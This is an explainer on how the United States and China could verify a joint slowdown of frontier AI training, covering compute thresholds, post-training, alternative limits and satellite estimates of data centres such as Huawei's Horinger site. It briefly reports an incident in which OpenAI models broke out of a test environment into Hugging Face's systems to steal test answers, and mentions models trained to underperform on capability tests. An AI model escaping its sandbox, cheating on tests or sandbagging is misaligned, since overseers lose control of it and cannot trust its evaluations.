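# Detecting a rival state's frontier AI training runs, and what a verified slowdown would require

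## What is the proposal, and why would a slowdown depend on it?

Verification of AI development means checking from outside how a company or state uses its AI computing power. Much of the work concerns frontier training runs, the months of computation that produce a model more capable than the best existing ones. Some researchers, AI company leaders and policy groups argue that the United States and China could jointly slow the development of such models if each could tell whether the other was training one. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, in which satellites and seismometers allowed rivals who distrusted each other to sign agreements and keep them. AI adds a difficulty, because a data centre training a forbidden model can hold the same chips, in the same kind of building, as one running a permitted model.

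### What a training run is

A modern AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does its task well. The arithmetic runs on AI chips, which do many multiplications and additions in parallel. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and specialists measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second, and usually less than half of that in training. Ten thousand H100s averaging 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each would complete about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

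The chips sit in data centres, which are buildings with heavy power supplies, cooling and fast network links. A group of chips that works together is called a cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of checking methods, estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of data, much of it text. The operator spreads a batch of the data over thousands of chips. Each chip calculates how far off the model's predictions were and how to change the parameters to reduce the error. The chips then pool these corrections over the network, update the model and start on the next batch. A run repeats this cycle many thousands of times. The chips usually have to wait for one another before each update,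 so the whole cluster goes through the cycle in sync.

In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model generates attempts at tasks such as programming problems. A checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software changes the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Once training ends, the operator runs the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference and doesn't change the parameters. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of generation, so it will be harder than pretraining for an observer to distinguish from inference.

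Most proposals would monitor AI chips. In the Center for Humane Technology podcast episode *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Janet Egan of the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, whereas chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates in the same episode that NVIDIA designs about 90% of the world's AI chips and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of those. Egan adds that China is slowly building its own supply, so this concentration may not last. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, also settles on chips, partly because the alternatives are harder for a verifier to track. Electricity has too many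 other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space.

### The proposal and where it came from

In the simplest form of the proposal, two states agree not to train any model beyond the current frontier, though both can keep running the models they have. Neither has to trust the other, because each watches the other's computing power closely enough to notice a forbidden run and considers itself bound only while it notices none. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, host Tristan Harris gave the example of a treaty under which everyone may run GPT-5 and nobody may train GPT-6. Egan replied that early research suggests an observer can tell training from inference, but perhaps not identify the training of GPT-6 in particular. Monitoring such a treaty would therefore require a definition of a next-generation run, and perhaps a compute threshold.

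The proposal comes from several sources. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), a post by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, dates the start of the field to a 2020 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google and several universities, written a month before the release of GPT-3. Those researchers wanted to make claims about AI development in general checkable. Later work has moved closer to the case of rival states. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) addresses how to find large training runs on a monitored cluster "without trusting the operator". Amodo argues that verification technology would let the US and China pace AI development "without having to naively trust one another".

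In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It is the fullest statement of the proposal by a company that trains frontier models. The essay is mainly about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and build its own successor without people. Favaro and Clark think the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development before then. For that, they write, developers would need systems to "verify that others globally have actually stopped or slowed" and to make sure that nobody could use the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. If such systems existed, Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause, provided the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

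Favaro and Clark also separate detectability from verifiability, and call detectability the lower standard. Detecting a violation means noticing a run that breaks the agreement, while verification requires good grounds for believing that the other side is keeping the agreement even when no violation has been detected. They judge that AI makes even the lower standard much harder to meet than other technologies do, because training runs "are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The chips and electricity used in a run also have many innocent uses. Arms control regimes such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades to build, longer than Favaro and Clark think the world has.

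An analysis from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's pause as a conditional, collective action that depends on effective verification, and infers that it could not work unless both the United States and China took part.

### Why neither side would slow down alone

The problem that detection is supposed to solve is easiest to see with two states and two choices.

| | State B slows down | State B continues |
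|---|---|---|
| State A slows down | Both gain time to make AI safer, and neither overtakes the other | B may take the lead. A has held back its own industry and still faces the dangers of B's models |
| State A continues | A may take the lead. B has held back its own industry and still faces the dangers of A's models | The race goes on, and both face its dangers in full |

If A slows down while B continues, A loses in two ways. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that, unless its developers secure it, would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction or would escape human control. A state that alone took precautions against such systems would weaken its own AI industry and remain exposed to those built elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to companies. Experts told Beatrice Nolan (2026) for her Fortune report *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,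 OpenAI, and Meta* that no single company can credibly slow down by itself, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

If B slows down, A's best choice depends on what A wants. Suppose first that A fears the technology more than it wants the lead. A would then prefer that both slow down, but it may continue anyway because it cannot tell whether B has stopped or is continuing in secret, and a wrong guess would be damaging. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. A good detector nearly solves it, because only doubt about B kept A from slowing down.

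Now suppose that A would rather continue while B holds back, so continuing is A's better choice whatever B does. If B has the same preferences, both continue, even though both might have preferred a joint slowdown to a race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and here knowledge of the other side is not enough. Detection matters because B can act on it by resuming its own run when it notices A's, turning A's secret lead into the open race in the bottom right of the table. Once A expects that response, its choice is between a joint slowdown and a joint race with whatever head start it could gain before B noticed.

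The argument for detection therefore holds only if B is able and willing to restart, the head start is small, and both governments prefer slowing together to racing. Detection cannot create that last preference. The American public might share it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer on why slowing down alone fails, cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Governments may weigh the matter differently, and much depends on what they believe a lead is worth. *The Race to What?* (Stefan Bauschard, 2026) asks how a marginal advantage in one frontier model would turn into military domination, and why so much of the debate leaves out manufacturing, energy and alliances. If a short lead brings little, even a slow or imperfect detector might deter cheating, but the detector has to be very good if a short lead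 could be decisive, as some in the AI companies fear.

On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Fist cites the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as a precedent. The treaty relies on a network of about 300 monitoring stations, and states could agree to ban underground explosions because seismologists could detect them. It opened for signature in 1996, and Fist notes that no signatory has tested since. Yet it has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The ability to detect violations made a ban possible, but it did not make these governments want one enough to ratify it.

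### What would slow down

"Slowdown" covers arrangements that would require quite different things of a verifier. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures a day later, when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They add that competition keeps companies and countries from slowing down unilaterally. They ask the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

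The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text. A first-day count quoted by Mowshowitz found 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google and its laboratory DeepMind (2%). The letter followed an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

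The letter is weaker evidence of support for a slowdown than its list of signatories suggests, because it asks only for preparation and the signatories want different things. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause", but Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The letter also doesn't specify what the tools would be. Some signatories were more specific, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who called for "credible, verifiable international coordination", and Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, who thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, thought the whole text played down the danger.

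The Institute for Progress, in a report of August 2026, objected that "pacing" is vague and proposed an if-then version. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that crossed that threshold would have an incentive to shift chips and staff from that research to serving existing models, building applications, or making further automation safer. Under this version, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Verification would also be harder, because a verifier would have to distinguish between kinds of research as well as detect that a cluster is training something. The institute recommends a consortium to develop verification technology, and separately asks US intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring foreign AI computing without the other side's help. The Center for American Progress'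 *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls on the two governments to discuss the subject in their own talks.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out the idea as a sequence of three steps. Two developments had persuaded him. AI had been speeding up AI development since about that summer, and the Hugging Face incident suggested what a more capable and equally misaligned group of AI agents might do.

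1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

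The steps need not come strictly in order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others. He calls the embedded evaluators the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable, but a company or government can refuse to host them. Evaluators inside American companies would give Beijing some evidence of American restraint, if Beijing believed them, but they would not give Washington any information about China. Detecting a rival's training runs becomes relevant in the third step.

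Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared in November and more firmly rejects stopping or pausing AI development. He calls this "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. He now describes the third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In a footnote, he welcomes an incident hotline between the two governments. Most of the essay concerns legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

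This is in some tension with his company's June essay, which treated a temporary pause as an option worth having and said that Anthropic would probably join one. The difference matters for detection because any large frontier run would violate a pause, so a verifier would only have to find one. Amodei's pacing "does not mean halting model training", so both sides would be openly training large models. The verifier would then need to know how large each run was, when it began and what the developer had done beforehand to make it safe.

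### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues divide the whole task into four parts, starting from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. Their scheme covers activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and leaves smaller projects alone. Operators first declare, confidentially, which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The verifier then has to establish that:

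- declared work is what the operator says it is, so that a model or an output really came from the stated data, code and computation;
- declared work has the properties that the agreement requires, such as a training run below an agreed size or a model that has passed certain safety tests;
- known data centres do no large-scale work beyond what the operator has declared;
- no large clusters exist that the operator has left out, whether as separate sites, inside known data centres or as chips scattered over many places.

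If all four hold, no large-scale violation can have taken place. If one fails, the strength of the others hardly matters, because a cheating state will pick the route where it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues therefore rate a verification regime by its weakest part. They note that a state could also combine a little unreported work in known data centres with a little hidden capacity elsewhere, each too small to count as large-scale. To address this, they suggest setting a lower limit for each part than for the whole, for instance half.

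The last two parts bear most directly on detecting a secret run, which must use either chips the verifier knows about or chips it does not, and the two cases call for different methods. The power measurements that Kimpson and colleagues study apply to a cluster that somebody is already monitoring, so they cannot help find an unreported one. The first part also matters, because an operator could report a training run as inference or understate its size. The second part matters least under a strict pause, because honestly reporting a frontier run would mean admitting a violation. It matters much more under an agreement that allows some training, because the verifier then has to compare each reported run with the permitted size and schedule.

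## What counts as training a next-generation model?

Negotiators need to define a next-generation model by a quantity that a verifier can measure, because a company could evade a ban on "GPT-6" by renaming the model. The usual choice is the amount of computation used in the training run.

### The compute threshold

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which an agreement bans a run, caps it or obliges the operator to report it. Four quantities give the size of a run:

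total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time moving data and waiting for one another. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

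100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in 29 days. A verifier who knows only the number and type of chips can still use the formula by setting utilisation to 100%, which gives the largest run the cluster could have completed in a given time.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a draft treaty with compute thresholds. The treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models. Its thresholds are therefore much lower than a slowdown would need.

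| Size of the run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, with its code, data and estimated FLOP, and the developer uses only approved techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Post-training normally means any training that follows pretraining, but the draft also uses the term for any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. The draft is inconsistent about the middle band. Its treaty text requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before a run in that band can start, while the commentary describes reporting without approval.

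Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they use computation as a proxy. They set the ban slightly below the computation used to train some models near the frontier in August 2025, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They did not expect models below 10^24 to be dangerous with that year's algorithms, and they wanted some margin for better ones. The post-training limit addresses the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it might stop large improvements to them. The lowest threshold is meant to leave hobbyists unregulated.

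They call all these numbers guesses. To support the principle, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced navies to scrap existing ships.

A low threshold makes verification harder because a violation can be small. The 100,000-chip cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, but about 320 of the same chips could reach it in 90 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility, rather than rely on spotting large runs. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is too slow to be a practical way to train a large new model. But they could reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about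 six months, so the cluster rule protects that limit much less.

A compute limit also needs rules for counting operations. Chips calculate faster in less precise number formats, often about twice as fast, so the same cluster's total can vary widely with the format used. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Their limits apply to each run, so a real treaty would also need a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model.

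### The same model for less computation

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The example run above uses more than three times that much compute.

His colleague Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capability has come from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own can miss capable models, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Relying on that threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's bill on frontier AI, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. Such a threshold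 decides which developers a regulator supervises, and a treaty that banned training runs at the same level would be far more restrictive.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. The figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic has not simply moved the missing computation to a later stage. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most Claude models and is consistent with the largest ones having used more. He guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, a threshold of 10^26 would still catch the biggest step forward but miss many smaller ones.

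How quickly do such numbers go out of date? Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, approached the question by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests, on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how steeply scores rise around that point. Researchers can then place models from different years on one scale and compare how much computation each needed for the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls roughly sixfold a year, though the uncertainty is wide. Scher and colleagues relied on an earlier estimate of threefold.

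At the sixfold rate, a developer could, a year later, match the model from the example run with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That would take 15 days on the same cluster, or 90 days on a sixth of the chips. The table continues the calculation for both rates.

| Years later | FLOP needed at sixfold gains | Chips needed for 90 days | FLOP needed at threefold gains | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
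| 0 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 17,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 2,800 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 460 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3,700 |

The figures measure the resources needed to reproduce a fixed level of capability. That is the right comparison for a pause, because the forbidden level would stay where it was when the agreement was signed. If the parties instead let the frontier advance slowly, training the next, more capable model may still require a very large run, as Nesov expects.

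A small developer may also gain less than the average suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique saves 10% of the computation at about 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. An agreement might also slow the research that produces these gains. Scher and colleagues would ban much of that research because, they argue, consumer computers would otherwise eventually be enough to build a dangerous model. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. According to the earlier estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

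A fixed threshold will therefore go out of date. The parties can lower it on a schedule, but the verifier must then find smaller runs every year, and detection gives less warning. MIRI's draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council of member states approves it. Either the United States or China could veto that approval.

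### Training that looks like inference

Even a well-chosen FLOP threshold works only if the verifier knows which operations to count. In pretraining, nearly all of them are part of the training run. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation is inference, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. During generation, the chips do much the same work as they would when serving customers. They don't have to stay synchronized with one another as long as they periodically receive the new parameters, so operators can run generation and updates on separate machines.

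By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token, which is a word or part of one, and about 6 to train on it. Generation can still take up most of the chip time, because chips run far below their peak speed when they produce text token by token, and developers discard much of that text. A verifier who counts FLOP and one who counts chip-hours could therefore disagree about how much of a cluster is being used for training.

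Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training, under a definition that covers "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". It seems sensible to include the computation that generates the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. In that case, generating a solution to a programming problem is ordinary inference if the solution goes to a customer, but part of a training run if the developer later uses it to update a model. The chips may do identical work in both cases, so a verifier has to find out what happens to the model's output.

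An agreement that ignored training after pretraining would miss much progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's disclosure for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3, but o3, which relied more on reinforcement learning, scored 149 on the index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. These comparisons are rough because the companies measured pretraining on different data and the index scores came from different test settings.

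The research organisation Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on pretraining but says that agreements might later have to cover post-training and inference.

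### Progress without one large run

Developers also improve their models through many experiments that are each far too small to cross a threshold. They train small models to compare designs, data and training methods, then use the best combination in a larger run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the process with a simple model:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

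Labour in the formula includes work by AI agents. Ideas and the chips to test them are of little use without each other. The formula doesn't require a single large run, so a company could obey a cap on training runs and still become much better at training.

Frontier companies can easily afford such experiments. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on the chips in the example. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost around $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's bill. The rest pays for research, other training runs and service to customers. A verifier would therefore have to find a forbidden run that made up only a small part of a very large fleet's work.

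### What else could an agreement limit?

Negotiators could choose a different quantity, or combine several. Each would send the verifier to look for something else.

| What the agreement limits | What a verifier would have to observe |
|---|---|
| Computation in one run | Which chips took part, for how long and at what utilisation, including generation for reinforcement learning |
| Total computing capacity | How many AI chips each side has, of what types and where, and how many new ones it acquires |
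| Measured capability | Test results from the strongest model, and evidence that it is the strongest and is not underperforming |
| Interval between models | When each run began, and which earlier model it built on |
| Automated AI research | How much of the research AI agents do, with how much compute and under whose supervision |

A cap on total capacity is the simplest to test, because it doesn't matter what the chips are doing. MIRI's draft includes the record-keeping that a cap would need, but not the cap itself. Each state would register the location, type and number of the chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where possible, and would update the register every 90 days. The disadvantage of a cap is that it would also limit running models for users, which produces most of AI's economic value.

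A cap would also slow progress by less than it cuts compute. If Tadepalli's formula is right and research labour stays the same, halving a developer's research compute cuts its progress by only 27%. To halve progress, the developer would have to give up almost four fifths of that compute. The true effect may be larger, because AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a cap would reduce research labour too. Tadepalli favours limiting only research compute, which would leave service to customers unrestricted. But the verifier would then again have to work out what chips are doing, in order to separate experiments from commercial service.

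Limits on measured capability come closer to what people fear. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss means a better model. Developers would agree on levels of loss and not go below each one until they had reached a given milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Unlike a count of FLOP, loss reflects better algorithms as soon as a developer uses them.

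In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures and found that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Radar Digital reports that measures of overall capability did not speed up as much, and that researchers disagree about why.

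Kaplan's main objection, which follows from the Sonnet figures, is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone could push developers to do more of it. He thinks this might create new safety risks. Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measurements of how far AI is developing its successors. Under a capability limit between rival states, every party also has a reason to score badly. An operator could submit a weaker model or train the real one to underperform. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore asks for proof that the tested model is the one in use, and warns that the science of such tests is still young. Testing also comes late, since a model must be at least partly trained before anyone can test it.

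A minimum interval between models sounds easier to check, and Nesov notes that Anthropic has itself postponed a pretraining run until January 2027. The effect of such a rule would depend on what starts the interval. The three Sonnet models would probably count as one model if it started with each pretraining run, and as three if it started with each release. Release dates are public but reveal little about models that a company keeps for its own use, so the verifier would need access inside the developer to know when a run began. An interval also wouldn't limit the size of each step, so a developer that had to wait a year could use the time for experiments and then make a bigger jump.

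The last option, a limit on automated AI research, addresses recursive self-improvement directly and is the hardest to observe. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. All three require access to the company's internal records. METR had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version, saying it could help competitors. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A Chinese inspector at an American company, or the reverse, would be unlikely to get more access than METR did.

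Scher and colleagues would check their ban on research mainly through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to make these methods practical. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar techniques in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows, since a new technique would be evidence of forbidden research. Monitoring that relies on people will become less effective as AI agents take over more of the work, because a project that needs fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers.

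An agreement on pacing could sensibly use a compute threshold to select runs for inspection and then judge the resulting models by their capability. Both steps work only for runs that the verifier knows about, because nobody can test a secret model or read the research logs of a secret laboratory. A secret run still needs chips, electricity and time, which a rival has some chance of noticing.

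## What can a state learn about a rival's AI data centres from outside?

National technical means are methods a state can use to check on another state without its permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five for AI: observation from satellites and aircraft, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Spies and intercepted communications can add to these. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring, and the paper suggests a similar commitment for AI.

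Most of the public evidence so far comes from satellite images, because private researchers can buy them and publish their analysis. The images are most useful for estimating how much computing power a site could hold.

### From cooling equipment to FLOP

A satellite can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment, but not the chips inside the building. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, a cabinet just over two metres tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts. An ordinary data centre rack draws about 10. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building.

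Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the inference step by step. The analyst first checks that the building is an AI data centre, which typically has large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size lacks this combination. The analyst then identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures their fans, preferably on images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

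IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and network)

peak FLOP per second = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Multiplying the site's peak computing speed by utilisation and time gives the size of the largest training run the site could complete in that time.

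Each step adds some error. The analyst may misidentify the cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Its model then estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

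Even when the analyst has identified the right type of cooling equipment, product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate. Epoch AI has done better in practice. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. It expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That expectation may be optimistic for a rival's sites, because Epoch AI tuned its model on some of its test cases and most of the data centres it studies are in the United States, where public permits can reveal mistakes.

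Estimating computing power from electricity can introduce a larger error, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months before the building opened. This works less well if the owner is unknown or buys in secret.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the method to a campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few or no cooling towers, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye excluded them and counted four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South.

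| Step | Estimate | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment to IT power | 286 MW in four buildings | Type of cooling and how hard the operator runs it |
| Share of racks in use | 216 MW in four buildings, of which 170 MW in the three already running | The occupancy rate of about 76% describes the whole Horinger district |
| IT power to chips | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older 910B chips in the three running buildings | Chip types inferred from Huawei's sales, with an assumed four-month delay before installation |
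| Chips to H100-equivalents | 81,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 | Huawei's own disclosures put a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100 |
| H100-equivalents to FLOP in 90 days | 2.5 × 10^26, or 1.1 to 4.4 × 10^26 across the same interval | Assumes 40% utilisation and every chip working on one run |

The last row uses the same chip speed and utilisation as the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster. The highest estimate is about four times the lowest, but even on the lowest, Horinger could pass 10^26 FLOP within 90 days. On the central estimate, it could do so in about 36 days. A verifier would therefore know that the site was capable of such a run, but not whether one was under way.

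Cottier and Bye checked the result against Huawei's sales. By August 2026 Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910C chips sold, which they consider plausible. But the check isn't fully independent, because they had already used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings. A different type of chip would change the estimate of the site's computing power considerably. If a Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts, servers and network included, 170 megawatts could run about 85,000 of them, with the computing power of more than 200,000 H100s. Huawei is unlikely to fill its flagship site with a competitor's chips, but an estimate could be similarly far out at a site whose owner had access to better hardware.

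On the central estimate, Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. These comparisons could help negotiators decide what each side would give up under a cap on total capacity, but they omit any sites the researchers missed. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power.

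Satellites also give early warning of new capacity. Epoch AI's timeline of the Huawei site at Horinger, *Huawei Horinger*, begins with land clearing in October 2023, 20 months before the first building was running. Another building was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028 and bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images can also be more reliable than developers' announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in the United Arab Emirates whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structure was complete, although an image from earlier that month showed that workers had not finished the foundations.

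### Are the chips running?

A finished building may be empty, so Cottier and Bye looked for signs of operation. They first required that a building look complete, with its cooling, generators and car parks in place and no construction going on. In one image they saw what appeared to be condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were spinning. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each.

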